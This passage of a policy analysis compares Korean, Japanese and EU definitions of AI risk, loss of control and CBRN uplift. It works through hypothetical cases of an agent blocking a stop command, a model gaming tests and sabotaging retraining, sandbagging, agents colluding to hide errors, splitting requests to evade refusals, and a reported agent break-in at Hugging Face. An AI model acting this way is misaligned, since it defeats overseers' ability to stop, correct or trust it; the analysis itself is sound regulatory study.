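| Stage | Use of the system | Whole life cycle |
| Limit | Technically foreseeable cases only | None in the definition |

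The newer wording partly addresses Kim and Hong's criticism because it combines possibility with severity, much as Article 3(2) of the EU Act does. However, it sets no level for either, and it appears in a notice that the ministry can change without going back to the National Assembly.

Removing "technically foreseeable" is potentially the larger change. The older draft would have let a company leave out a danger it had no technical reason to expect, an exception the newer definition lacks. According to Digital Policy Alert, the safety guideline, issued between the two drafts, covers "reasonably foreseeable" risks. If the ministry adopts the notice as drafted, a company that used the guideline to exclude an unlikely danger would be relying on a non-binding text that conflicts with a binding one.

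The August draft still uses public safety to define an AI safety incident, which occurs when a risk materialises because of a failure of the AI "or the like", or when there is serious harm to public safety. A company therefore assesses possible harm to people and their rights beforehand and reports serious harm to public safety afterwards, though the two kinds of harm will overlap in most accidents.

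### How much "fundamental rights" lets in

The Korean definition is wider than the EU's in the kinds of harm it covers. BSA points out that the fundamental rights in Articles 10 to 37 of the Korean constitution include equality, the choice of occupation, privacy, freedom of expression and property. A covered system would therefore infringe privacy if it revealed someone's medical history, and equality if it wrongly rejected a job applicant because of her sex. The EU definition would include these harms only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities and could spread at scale, but the Korean draft has no such condition. The 10^26 threshold and the decree's other conditions sharply limit which systems the draft applies to, but it sets almost no limit on the kinds of harm that count.

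BSA wants the ministry to define both risk and safety incidents by concrete and severe harm, such as death, serious injury or major damage to property. It warns that if companies have to report every risk that materialises, including trivial errors, they will be tempted to assess fewer risks. This is a sensible argument for a high reporting threshold but a poor one for narrowing the definition of risk, which would itself allow companies to assess fewer risks. Assessments are useful mainly because they can take account of alarming behaviour in tests before a system causes severe harm.

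Baker Botts says the 2025 package of drafts extended governance to bias, misuse, autonomy and transparency risks. These labels are broad. "Misuse", for example, could refer to a weapon or to a forged school essay. The draft guideline also drew on EU and US standards, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, so a company that followed those references would find more specific lists. It is unconfirmed whether the final guideline has its own list of risk types. The guideline is voluntary, so a company may depart from any list it contains.

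Korean researchers had drawn up such lists before the Act came into force. In *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석*, a report for the Software Policy & Research Institute, 노재원, 유재흥, 장진철 and colleagues (2024) warned that future frontier models might be impossible to control, and analysed cases of malicious use and malfunction. A ministry fund paid for the report, which carries a notice that it may differ from the ministry's official view. The report shows that the vocabulary was available in Korean, but it does not show that the ministry adopted it.

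### Japan's wide idea of safety

Japan's AI Act has no equivalent of the Korean definition. The closest provision is Article 3, on the Act's basic principles, which refers to the danger that developing or using AI for improper purposes or by inappropriate means will contribute to crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to the peace of people's lives or to their rights and interests. The article requires the state to take measures against this danger, including measures for transparency, but does not require developers to assess anything.

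Japan's two conditions differ in emphasis from the Korean definition. Both describe faults in what people do, with "improper purposes" implying a bad actor and "inappropriate means" a careless one. Neither fits very well when a model develops a dangerous tendency despite careful work by an honest company, although an official could argue that releasing such a model is itself inappropriate.

J-AISI defines AI safety much more broadly. The first version of its evaluation guide describes it as a state in which, under a human-centred approach, a system maintains safety and fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Safety and fairness serve to reduce the social risks of using AI, including physical, psychological and economic risks. Security concerns weaknesses in the system and outside attacks. Version 1.20 of the guide, dated July 2026, still has a chapter on AI safety and also covers agents.

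Under the guide's definition, a model is unsafe if it creates a physical risk, such as by helping someone poison a reservoir, but also if it treats loan applicants unfairly or cannot explain its answers. The definition is so broad that it gives developers little help in deciding where to start. It sets no severity threshold and covers human control only through the phrase "human-centred". The guide deals with the practical choices in its evaluation perspectives and test items.

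The guidelines of December 2025 are more concrete about behaviour. They cover a model's unintended behaviour and malfunctions as well as people's misuse of it for cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes. They set no minimum amount of harm for either kind of risk.

Japan's AI Basic Plans divide risks into technical, social and national security risks. These categories help a government decide which ministry handles each risk, but they overlap. An AI-assisted cyberattack is a social risk if it targets a shop, because it is a crime, and a national security risk if it targets a military network. Either attack is also a technical risk if an agent starts it because of a fault in its training. A developer cannot learn from the categories whether it must test for such attacks.

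### Help with a pathogen

Two cases show how far the Korean and Japanese wording covers risks it does not name. In both, the model passes the Korean compute threshold and uses the most advanced technology. A signatory of the EU Code would not need to argue over whether either case is covered, because CBRN and loss of control are specified systemic risks.

In the first case, a man with a biology degree tries to grow a dangerous pathogen and fails. He describes the failure to a model, which corrects his method well enough for it to work. The police arrest him before he releases anything.

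Under South Korea's August 2026 draft, this is a risk on almost any reading, because people could die and the potential harm is severe. The definition covers the possibility that life will be infringed and does not require the AI to do the infringing, so it would not help the developer to object that the man, and not the model, would have done the killing. A better objection is that the man could have found the answer in a textbook, but the draft does not explain how to allow for this. An official could borrow an idea from the separate draft guideline on high-impact AI (systems used in sensitive fields such as medicine and hiring), which Bae, Kim & Lee describe as including a comparison with the existing baseline of risk. If the correction took expert knowledge, that comparison would count against the developer.

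Under the September 2025 draft, this case would have depended on whether the risk was "technically foreseeable". A developer that had never tested its model's knowledge of biology could have argued that it had no technical evidence of the danger, and so benefited from not testing. The draft's "public safety" wording would not have helped the developer, since an outbreak endangers the public. The guideline's "reasonably foreseeable" is stricter, at least in its natural meaning, because it suggests asking what a careful developer would have expected. After the G7 put biological weapons on a public list in 2023, a careful developer would have known of the possibility.

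It is less clear whether the company must report the case. Nobody has been harmed, so no risk has materialised in the ordinary sense, and the arrest probably does not count as a safety incident. If the man had released the pathogen, the company might cite the words "a failure of the AI or the like" and argue that its model answered a question correctly and so did not fail. The ministry would have to rely on "or the like", or on the separate reference to serious harm to public safety. That reference could decide the question, because it covers harm that a model helped to cause while working correctly.

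Japan's rules cover this case because making a biological weapon is a crime. It falls under Article 3 of the AI Act and the request in the December guidelines to assess criminal misuse, and the developer does not have to judge whether the public was in danger. But "other crimes" also includes shoplifting, and the phrase does not give pathogens priority over more common offences. A company with a limited budget could reasonably test first for fraud, which it sees every day.

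### An agent that resists being stopped

In the second case, an agent is sorting old invoices in a company's closed test environment when an engineer orders it to stop. The agent blocks the command and keeps sorting, without making a mistake.

Under the August 2026 draft, blocking a stop command can count as a risk even if it harmed no one, as long as it creates a possibility that someone's life, bodily safety or fundamental rights will be infringed. The developer would say it creates no such possibility, because the test involved only invoices in a closed environment. An official could reply that the definition covers the whole life cycle. The same model may later run a hospital's systems, and the test has shown how it might react there when a doctor tries to switch it off. This reply is convincing for a general-purpose model, which the developer intends to sell for many uses, but it would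 be weak for a program that will only ever sort invoices.

The ministry's statements support both sides. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung described the safety duty as preparation for the sudden arrival of superintelligence-level AI (ZDNet Korea, 2026, *"글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다"*), and an agent that refuses to stop is an obvious worry with such AI. But in the same message Ryu stressed that the law's safeguards operate only where people's lives and fundamental rights may be at stake, which the developer of the invoice agent could cite in its favor.

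The phrase "public safety" in the September 2025 draft would have favoured the developer, because an agent in a closed environment endangers no member of the public. Connecting the agent to a power grid would have changed the answer, even though its behaviour was the same. The wording made the risk depend on where the agent was used, but an engineer would want to know how the agent tends to behave before choosing where to use it.

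"Foreseeable" would have caused more trouble, because it can apply to either the behaviour or the harm. After the test, the company can foresee that the agent will resist again, but it may not be able to foresee how this would hurt anyone. If the rule requires only the behaviour to be foreseeable, the company has to assess it. If the harm must also be technically foreseeable, the company can wait until someone demonstrates how a blocked command could lead to an injury, which is hard to do in advance for loss of control. The newer draft leaves foreseeability out of the definition, which removes the developer's best argument for waiting.

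The event is almost certainly not a reportable incident in South Korea, because it infringed no rights and did not harm the public. According to BSA's letter, California's frontier AI law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. The invoice agent might not qualify, since it resisted openly. But the wording shows that a legislator can define a harmless warning sign as an incident without requiring reports of every wrong answer. BSA cites the law to support a definition based on concrete harm, though this part of the law does not support one.

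For now, the argument would have few consequences, because during the grace period the government will investigate and impose fines only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious human rights violations (ZDNet Korea, 2026, *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"*). An agent that has harmed nobody is not such a case, and neither is the pathogen case if the police intervene before anyone is harmed.

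Japan's voluntary wording fits the agent better than the Korean definition does. The December guidelines address unintended behaviour, and an agent that blocks a stop command is behaving in an unintended way, whatever it is sorting. The company does not have to explain who might be harmed later. The AI Guidelines for Business also fit the agent, because they ask that AI be kept controllable by people where its nature and use require this.

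The word "unintended" could also exclude behavior that a developer trained into the agent on purpose. If the company had trained the agent to ignore interruptions so that careless users could not spoil long tasks, it could describe the blocked command as a design choice. The agent would be doing what its developer wanted, though more thoroughly than the engineer expected. The request for controllability would still apply, but the company would judge for itself whether sorting invoices requires it.

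The Japanese AI Act puts little additional pressure on companies. Article 16 tells the state to analyse cases in which improper or inappropriate use or development of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and to do other research that helps promote AI. The state may then give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. The invoice agent has infringed nobody's rights, so an official could investigate it only under the general research power.

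## Loss of control

The EU Code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do. In Appendix 1.4, Samwald and colleagues describe it as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A definition based on harm would be a poor fit for an agent that blocks a stop command while it sorts invoices, because the agent has hurt nobody.

### The abilities people may lose

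Directing a model means getting it to do what one asks and nothing one would forbid. Modifying it means changing how it behaves, for example by retraining it. Shutting it down means stopping it and any copies from running. The definition joins these abilities with "or", so losing any one of them counts as loss of control. For example, if engineers retrain a model to stop flattering users, and it behaves well while they check it but flatters again afterwards, they can't reliably modify it, even though they can still shut it down.

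The word "reliably" makes the definition stricter, because a stop command that works nine times in ten gives people some control but not reliable control. Even a stop command that always works is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know that a second copy of the AI system is running elsewhere.

Read literally, the definition would cover a chatbot that keeps using bullet points after a user has told it not to. The Code's entries on cyber offence and harmful manipulation contain terms that indicate scale, such as "large-scale" and "large populations", but the entry on loss of control has none. However, a signatory can rely on the Code's recital on resolving doubts to leave out harm this slight.

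Appendix 1.2 helps identify the serious cases by listing characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, including speed that may outpace countermeasures and changes that are hard or impossible to reverse. A model that has copied itself to unknown servers could have both, because its developer couldn't find the copies to recall them.

The definition leaves open which humans must keep control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can no longer shut down every copy. Each user can still stop their own, so on the most natural reading people have not lost control of the model. But if the model turns out to have a dangerous tendency, nobody can correct it in every copy. The Code lists release and distribution strategies among the sources of systemic risk, so a signatory should consider this problem before publishing the weights.

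### The causes listed in the Code

The Code lists several possible sources of loss of control. The broadest is misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what people intend or value. Others are deception, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking, in which a model gathers access or resources beyond what its task needs. The list also includes self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI.

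The least obvious item is self-reasoning, which Appendix 1.3 explains as a model's ability to reason about itself or its surroundings, including to detect when someone is evaluating it. This is harmless in itself, but it can make other faults harder to find.

Suppose a company wants a model to solve customers' problems and trains it to close as many complaints as possible. The model learns to close complaints whether or not it has solved the problem, so it is misaligned. It also recognizes test complaints by the customers' invented-looking names and handles those honestly. The engineers see excellent test results and release it. If they later discover the trick and the model sabotages their attempt to retrain it, they have lost the ability to modify it. They were unlikely to foresee this because the model's self-reasoning and deception spoiled the test that should have revealed the misalignment.

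Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluators to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving them, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately performing worse in a test than it could). A good test score is therefore not enough if the evaluators haven't considered whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

The word "autonomously" makes this item narrower than its Hiroshima counterpart, because the creation of AI counts as a possible cause only when a model does it on its own. The final text also partly retains the first draft's separate entry on automated AI research, by listing the ability to automate such research among the capabilities in Appendix 1.3, alongside the abilities to evade human oversight, plan over long periods and self-replicate.

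### What a model tends to do

Appendix 1.3 lists propensities separately from capabilities, because a model that can evade oversight may never try to. Another model may try constantly but lack the skill to succeed. It may be easier to catch today, but a more capable successor with the same tendency would be dangerous, and a developer that measures only capabilities would miss that tendency in the earlier model.

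The listed propensities relevant to control include misalignment, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, harmful resistance to goal modification, power-seeking and "lawlessness". The Code describes lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the protected interests of those affected. An agent that enters another company's server because the password was easy to guess would fit this description, even if it was pursuing an ordinary task.

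Two items concern several models at once, which may collude or may coordinate badly and come into conflict. Suppose a company uses one agent to pay suppliers and another to check the payments. If the second agent covers up the first's mistakes, the company's supervision fails, even though each agent would still stop on command. Testing each agent alone might not reveal the problem.

Finding one of these propensities in a model doesn't prove that people will lose control of it, because that also depends on the model's abilities and surroundings.

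### Malfunctions, misuse and unchecked decisions

A model that adds up an invoice wrongly has malfunctioned, but nobody has lost control, because its owner can correct it or switch it off. The Code's definition of loss of control reflects this difference. It doesn't list a lack of reliable performance as a cause, although Appendix 1.3 includes it among the propensities. A malfunction becomes a loss of control if the owner can no longer correct it, for instance because the model keeps restoring the faulty version of its software.

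Misuse differs in another way, because the model does exactly what a person wants but the wrong person is directing it, as when a fraudster has it write convincing letters to pensioners. Theft of a model's weights is harder to classify, because the developer can no longer shut down the stolen copy but the thief can. The Code's glossary uses a single term, "(self-)exfiltration", for the removal of weights from secure storage by either the model or an intruder, even though a human still controls the copy after a theft and perhaps nobody does after the model's own escape.

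A lack of human oversight in one decision is also different from loss of control. Suppose a bank lets a model refuse loans and nobody checks the refusals. Applicants may suffer, but the bank still has control because it could assign a clerk to the task or replace the model. The Code sensibly lists the level of human oversight among the circumstances that can contribute to a systemic risk. An unsupervised model has more opportunity to escape control, but many unsupervised models have neither the ability nor the tendency to do so.

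### South Korea's duty of human oversight

The natural Korean terms for these dangers are 통제 상실 (loss of control), 자율 복제 (autonomous replication) and 기만 (deception). The August 2026 draft of the safety notice, which BSA commented on before its adoption, uses none of them in its definition of risk. Whether they appear elsewhere in the draft or in the final safety guideline is unconfirmed. The available evidence therefore does not show that South Korea names loss of control as a risk category, but it does not rule this out.

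Korean research is more explicit. The 2024 report by 노재원 and colleagues lists 제어 불가 (the impossibility of control) separately from unintended results, which distinguishes a model that people can't control from one that produces something unexpected.

Korean developers can also read about the EU category in Korean. 최, 송 and colleagues, in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, translate and explain the EU Code for Korea's AI Safety Institute. They describe the guide as reference material, say that the English original takes precedence, and state that the guide does not represent any institution's official position. A company could use the EU definition in the guide when deciding what to test, but that definition is not a Korean rule.

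South Korea requires human oversight of high-impact AI, which sounds close to a rule on loss of control. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's summary of the September 2025 drafts, a system could be high-impact only if it was used in one of ten fields and its effect on people's lives, safety or rights was serious enough. The fields included energy and drinking water supply, medical devices, nuclear facilities, criminal investigation, hiring and credit decisions, transport and the assessment of students.

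The draft guideline asked businesses to establish standards, procedures and methods that allow people to intervene in such a system. It also asked them, once the system was in use, to plan regular inspections, prevent errors and declining performance, and provide training. In a hospital, this could mean ensuring that a doctor can overrule a diagnostic system and knows when to distrust it.

These measures can help people keep control of an AI system, for example by letting a doctor interrupt it. But the duty depends mainly on where people use the AI. A small program that ranks job applicants may need human oversight even if it could never copy itself or deceive its developer. The duty doesn't cover a frontier model in laboratory tests that may be able to do both, if nobody is using it in one of the ten fields.

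The duty also assumes that human intervention will work if a business provides for it. The invoice agent's developer had provided a stop command, but the agent blocked it. A company could write an excellent procedure for stopping an agent without testing whether the agent tries to block it. The oversight duty and the EU category therefore encourage some of the same measures but address different dangers.

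### Chains of malfunctions in Japan's second plan

The second AI Basic Plan from Japan's Cabinet Office describes several developments close to loss of control. It gives large-scale failures caused by "chains of malfunctions" as an example of technical risk from agentic AI. In such a chain, one agent might misread a warehouse's stock and order a thousand pallets of milk, a second might hire lorries to fetch them, and a third might cancel other deliveries to make room. This would be expensive, but a manager could still stop all three agents. It would become a loss of control only if the chain moved too fast for the people responsible to stop it, or if the agents stopped obeying them.

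The plan also calls for technical standards for building "control functions" into the design of AI models, and for technical evaluations based on them. This is closer to the EU definition because it concerns how people keep control, but the plan doesn't specify what the functions must do. It uses a similar phrase for technologies against false information generated with AI, where "control" seems to mean limiting what a system produces. A filter that blocks fake news could be a control function in that sense, but it wouldn't help stop an AI agent that people could no longer control.

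The plan's introduction describes "AI creating AI" as a new capability, made possible by the practical use of AI for programming. It presents this as progress, alongside better reasoning and the ability to process images and sound. The EU Code instead lists the autonomous creation of AI among the possible causes of loss of control. The two texts don't necessarily disagree, because a programmer who uses one model to write the software for another may remain fully in charge. The risk grows as the programmer stops directing or understanding the work.

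A note to the plan describes three arrangements for human responsibility that are still under discussion. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part directly in the task. With a "human on the loop", a person designs and monitors the process but leaves the work to the AI. With a "human in the lead", people use AI as a tool and keep the initiative. The note doesn't favor any of the three or discuss deception, but the second arrangement relies heavily on honest information from the AI, since a person who only monitors it can do little if it conceals what it is doing.

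Neither the introduction nor the governance section of the provisional English translation names loss of control. It is unconfirmed whether the full Japanese original names it anywhere.

### How J-AISI arrived at "observation and control"

J-AISI's evaluation guide deals with control in much more detail. The institute's summary of the guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）概要* (2026), explains how it revised the guide for agents. The institute compared agents with simpler systems built on language models and drew a general plan of an agent's parts and its connections to the outside world. It then took more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents and sorted them into risks arising in particular components and the harm that could follow.

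Many of these risks fitted the guide's ten existing evaluation perspectives, such as security and fairness, and the institute added tests for agents to some of those perspectives. Other risks didn't fit, because agents act independently and connect to other systems. For these, the institute created a new heading, "observation and control" (観測と制御), with one perspective on autonomous behaviour and another on interaction with the external environment.

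J-AISI's guide uses "observation" to mean continuously monitoring the whole agent system to detect problems, such as an agent running a process it has no authority to run. "Control" means having a way to stop or correct the system when a problem appears. The guide adds both to ordinary preventive measures because J-AISI concluded from literature and expert interviews that prevention alone might not handle every risk from agents. Tests before release may also miss some of what an agent will do.

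The guide grades agents by autonomy. An assisting agent follows human instructions, a semi-autonomous one needs approval for risky decisions, and a fully autonomous one works without continuous supervision but should still stay within purposes and limits that people have set beforehand. The guide's glossary, drawing on a Japanese industrial standard, defines autonomy more radically, as the ability to change one's intended field of use or goals without outside intervention, control or oversight. An agent with that ability could already be beyond the control that the guide wants people to keep.

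### What the guide suggests testing

The preventive items for autonomous behaviour are whether the agent can access only the information and tools it needs, and whether the system prevents it from handling files without permission. For example, an agent that books meetings needs access to a calendar but not permission to delete the company's accounts.

The observation items are more specific to loss of control. Developers should check whether they can detect unauthorised changes to the agent's memory and risky actions such as deleting files or gaining higher access rights. They should also be able to see whether the agent drifts from its original goal, or from the user's intention, as it runs for longer. A short test could miss this drift. For example, an agent asked to reduce a factory's electricity bill might switch off unused lights at first and safety equipment weeks later.

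Another item is whether the developer can obtain and check an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces while working. The guide notes that some people argue against collecting or storing such text for safety reasons. It suggests that developers who keep the text consider encrypting it and decrypting it only to find the cause of a deviation or improper action.

For control, the guide suggests checking whether a person can intervene when something abnormal happens during a risky task, or when the agent's goal no longer matches the user's intention. In the factory, someone should be able to stop the agent before it turns off the fire alarms. The guide recommends testing the intervention and stop functions in realistic conditions. Testing the invoice agent this way would reveal that the command failed.

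The perspective on external interaction extends these checks beyond the agent. Developers should prevent the agent from sending harmful requests or confidential information outside, and from bypassing safety devices on machines it operates. They should be able to see how many agents are running and what each has done. If an agent misuses a tool, or its fault spreads to other agents, a person should be able to stop it.

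### How far the guide matches the EU definition

The guide's appendix names several dangers that the test items don't name. One is 制御不能 (an uncontrollable state), which according to the guide could result when an agent evades its safeguards. The table compares the main parts of the EU definition with the closest wording in the guide.

| EU Code | J-AISI guide, version 1.20 |
|---|---|
| Ability to direct | Test items on drift from goals and user intentions |
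| Ability to modify | Control includes correcting a system, but no item tests whether a model resists retraining |
| Ability to shut down | Test items on human intervention and stopping |
| Misalignment | Named as アライメントの不一致 |
| Deception | Deceptive answers and manipulation of human trust |
| Self-replication | Named as 自己増殖性, without a dedicated test item |
| Resistance to goal modification | Not named, closest to evasion of safeguards |
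| Power-seeking | Only seizure of access rights |
| Self-reasoning | Not named as a risk |
| Self-improvement | Only a reference to self-learning as a route to an uncontrollable state |
| Autonomous creation of AI | Agents generating further agents |

The guide covers most of the practical problem. It describes an agent that pretends to be obedient to get around a safety device, and it recognises that hostile behaviour can result from an agent's own reasoning as well as from an outside attacker. Japan's voluntary guidance therefore names important forms of loss of control, but it doesn't combine them into one category as the EU Code does.

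The guide also includes a danger that the EU list of causes leaves out. An agent may generate so many alerts and approval requests that its human supervisors can't keep up. They still have the authority to refuse, but they approve requests without reading them or notice a problem too late. This can happen even if the agent doesn't deceive or resist anyone. The EU definition could cover it, because the supervisors can no longer reliably direct the model and the Code doesn't limit loss of control to the causes it lists.

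A more important difference is what developers examine. Many of the guide's items on control test the safeguards around an agent, such as access rights, logs and stop functions. An agent could try to escape every day and still pass these items if the safeguards caught it each time. The developer would have good reason to worry about a more capable successor, but wouldn't necessarily learn from these items how often the agent had tried. The EU Code's list of propensities directs attention to an agent's tendency to make such attempts.

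The guide also has an advantage because it covers the whole agent system. If an honest model's stop button doesn't work because a supplier installed it badly, testing the model alone will miss the fault. The Code requires signatories to consider software and tools that people may foreseeably combine with a model, but the guide is more concrete about checking the finished system. Developers would benefit from using both, especially for agents that act for long periods without supervision.

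### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was clearly a cyber incident. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on what the evaluators had asked the agents to do, how the agents behaved, and which text one applies.

The EU Code gives the strongest grounds for calling the attack a loss of control. If the evaluators meant the agents to work only in a test environment and the agents attacked an outside company, the evaluators had failed to direct them reliably. That failure would be enough under the Code's definition, even though the evaluators could shut the agents down after noticing the attack. The Code would apply even while the agents were still under evaluation, because it extends risk assessment to development before a model reaches the market.

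A developer could object that the agents' task was to find and exploit weaknesses, and that they merely did it too well in a badly sealed environment, so engineers should fix the environment and leave the agents' goals alone. This objection is strong if someone had entered Hugging Face as the target by mistake, because the agents would then have followed a bad instruction. It is weak if the agents had good reason to know that Hugging Face was out of bounds, because poor security may explain how they got out but not why they attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Evidence that they hid their actions or ignored a stop command would further strengthen the case for loss of control.

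A signatory wouldn't have to choose between the two labels, since it must assess both cyber offence and loss of control. But if it analysed the event only as cyber offence, it might examine only how skilled the agents were. To assess loss of control, it would also have to examine why they went beyond their task and whether they would do so again with a different task.

Under the August 2026 Korean draft, an official could call the break-in a risk if it threatened the privacy or property of Hugging Face's users. Whether it did would depend on what the agents could reach, and the official would have no reason under the definition to examine the agents' disobedience separately. The oversight duty for high-impact AI would help little, because hosting AI models is not one of the ten fields it covers.

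The break-in fits the Japanese plan's concern about autonomous cyberattacks better than its phrase about chains of malfunctions. J-AISI's guide comes closest to the EU result. A developer would examine, under autonomous behaviour, whether the agents had departed from their goal. It would also examine, under external interaction, the attack on an outside system, whether its monitoring had recorded the harmful requests, and whether someone could have stopped the agents in time. But the developer could treat the event as a failure of its safeguards, repair them, and never investigate whether the agents were inclined to break out again.

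## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

A model can help someone get further in making a weapon than they could have without it. This can happen while the model does exactly what that person asks, so it need not involve a loss of control. The EU Code describes CBRN risk in terms of this help, Japan's evaluation guide in terms of what a system outputs, and Japan's second AI Basic Plan in terms of terrorism.

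### The two tests in the EU Code

In Appendix 1.4, Samwald and colleagues describe the risk as one of "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". This includes a model that makes the "barriers to entry" significantly lower for people with malicious intent, and one that makes the "potential impact" significantly greater. Either effect counts at any stage, from designing or obtaining a weapon or dangerous material to releasing or using it.

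Barriers to entry are whatever stops most people from trying or succeeding, such as a lack of skill, money or equipment. A model lowers them if it does the work of a chemist whom a violent group has failed to recruit. A model can also increase the potential impact of a group that is already dangerous, without making any new group dangerous. For example, it could show trained chemists who can make a poison without help how to release it so that it reaches five times as many people.

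The two tests correspond roughly to probability and severity, which the AI Act combines in its definition of risk. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack, one in 500 would succeed, and each success would kill 50 people. The expected result is two successful attacks and 100 deaths. If a model raises the chance of success to one in 100, the expected result rises to ten successful attacks and 500 deaths. If the model instead makes each successful attack five times as deadly, the expected number of successful attacks stays at two, but deaths also rise to 500. A developer that studied only beginners would miss the second case.

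The Code doesn't specify how large an increase is "significant". It lists "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events can do disproportionate damage, among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. That characteristic fits CBRN risks better than most others, which is a reason to take small changes in a low success rate seriously.

The definition is wider than the two tests, because the Code's glossary explains that "including" introduces a minimum, not a complete list. The definition's opening words cover accidents, so it would include a well-meaning laboratory that follows a model's advice and makes a harmless microbe dangerous. The test about barriers would not cover this case because nobody is malicious.

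Unlike the Seoul statement, the Code covers radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones, and it does not limit the risk to non-state actors. The CBRN entry omits explosives, but Appendix 1.3 lists "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" next to CBRN capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory may therefore have to consider some other weapons in its open search.

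### Dangerous information and uplift

An answer can contain dangerous information without giving anyone uplift. For example, naming the nerve agent used in a famous attack and describing its effects on the body does not bring a reader closer to having the weapon.

Answers that look harmless can also provide uplift. Someone growing bacteria might ask why the culture keeps dying, how to clean a piece of equipment, or which supplier delivers fastest. Students ask such questions every day, but for a person with a harmful plan, the answers may remove obstacles that would have made them give up, even if they never mention a weapon.

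Uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it. If the chances are 12% and 10%, the uplift is two percentage points, however alarming the model's answers sound. For experts who would succeed anyway, uplift must instead compare how much harm they could cause with and without the model. A single answer from the model is not enough to determine either measure, because both depend on who is asking and what other resources they have.

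### J-AISI's test of harmful output

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (version 1.10, March 2025, English translation) covers CBRN under the heading "Control of Toxic Output". The evaluator gives the system test data with harmful information in the input or the expected output, then checks whether the system can leave that information out or refuse to answer. Examples include information that could be used for CBRN, cyberattacks, terrorism or other crimes, and discriminatory language that could hurt a user's feelings.

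J-AISI keeps the item in version 1.20, asking whether the system withholds information usable for "サイバー攻撃やテロなどの犯罪、CBRN" (crimes such as cyberattacks and terrorism, and CBRN). This is the only mention of CBRN in the text of the July 2026 guide. A new table in the appendix lists harms that AI agents could cause, but its examples of misuse are phishing, malware, false information and deepfakes, with no weapons.

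The phrase "could be used for" is very broad. A weather forecast could be used to plan the release of a gas, and a school chemistry book could teach someone to handle acids. A developer won't make its system refuse every request for such information, so it has to decide which information is dangerous enough to test. The guide gives no list, severity threshold or sample questions for that decision.

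The new version adds items for agents to the same section. Under these items, developers should check whether an agent considers the user's situation and the task's purpose when choosing a response, and whether the system can detect and block harmful information that the agent exchanges with the outside. J-AISI suggests detecting it with a dictionary of forbidden strings or a second agent that monitors the first. A dictionary might catch the name of a poison in an email, but it would probably miss an order for five ordinary chemicals, even though placing that order could be the agent's most useful help to a poisoner.

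### Why refusals don't measure uplift

Refusal tests measure a system's safeguards, while uplift studies measure how much a model changes what people can achieve. A system can look safe on either measure and unsafe on the other, as the four invented systems in the table show.

| System | Result in a refusal test | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that answers every question | Fails | Little, because its answers are wrong or easy to find elsewhere |
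| Strong model that refuses direct questions about weapons but helps with each laboratory problem | Passes | Possibly large |
| Strong model with published weights, from which users can remove the safeguards | Passes as released | Possibly large after the change |
| Strong model that detects and withholds dangerous help, available only through the developer's website | Passes | Little, as long as the safeguards hold |

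Developers should still test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. For the last system in the table, reliable safeguards are the reason a dangerous ability does little damage. But passing such a test doesn't show how much harm the model could do if someone got around the safeguards, so the developer can't tell from it how strong they need to be.

The Code's glossary addresses this in its definition of "model". When signatories assess systemic risk, the term includes widely used versions, the most advanced versions, and versions with few or no safeguards. The glossary also describes "model elicitation" as technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do. Asking a question once and recording the refusal would be unlikely to qualify.

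Users can try to get around a refusal by splitting a request into harmless parts. J-AISI's guide covers part of this problem. For systems that handle images, its section on harmful output includes testing combinations of text and pictures that are harmless separately but harmful together. Its privacy section includes checking whether someone could identify a person by combining several answers. The guide has no such item for weapons, although a user could assemble instructions for a weapon in the same way.

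The section on data quality comes closer to addressing uplift. Both versions include an item on whether the data contain information that could be used for cyberattacks or terrorism. If a developer removes such information before training, the model may be less able to help with an attack, even without its safeguards. But the item doesn't measure what the trained model can do, and the model may still work out some of the missing steps from ordinary textbooks.

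If a test only rewards refusals, a system could pass by refusing every question about viruses, which would make it useless to a vaccine researcher. The Code's recitals encourage developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that this precision takes more technical effort. The agent item on the user's situation and purpose could help, but an attacker can also claim to be a vaccine researcher.

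### Victims who never used the system

Version 1.10 of the guide focuses mainly on a system's direct impact on its end users. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives discrimination and psychological harm from offensive language as examples. CBRN risks fit badly into this scope because the people harmed may not be end users. If someone uses a chatbot to poison a water supply, he is the end user, but the people harmed are those who drink the water.

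The section on toxic output is somewhat wider, because it also aims to protect the lives and property of "other stakeholders". An evaluator who tests for CBRN information is therefore following the guide, but the guide offers no method for estimating how many people an attack might harm. It treats wider effects on society as a separate problem that needs more study.

In version 1.20, J-AISI extended the main scope to the external environments that a system accesses, such as networks, databases and other companies' services. For agents, developers should also consider indirect effects where appropriate. This wider scope can cover an agent that orders chemicals for a poisoner. It doesn't cover a chatbot that only tells him what to order, even though the effect on the victims is also indirect and the harm to them is the same.

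The guide doesn't say that developers should ignore such victims. A developer could combine it with the AI Guidelines for Business, which repeat the G7's wording on lower barriers to entry and so address uplift directly. Japan's voluntary guidance therefore covers the right issue, but the guide's test item doesn't measure uplift.

### How CBRNE terrorism entered Japan's AI Basic Plan

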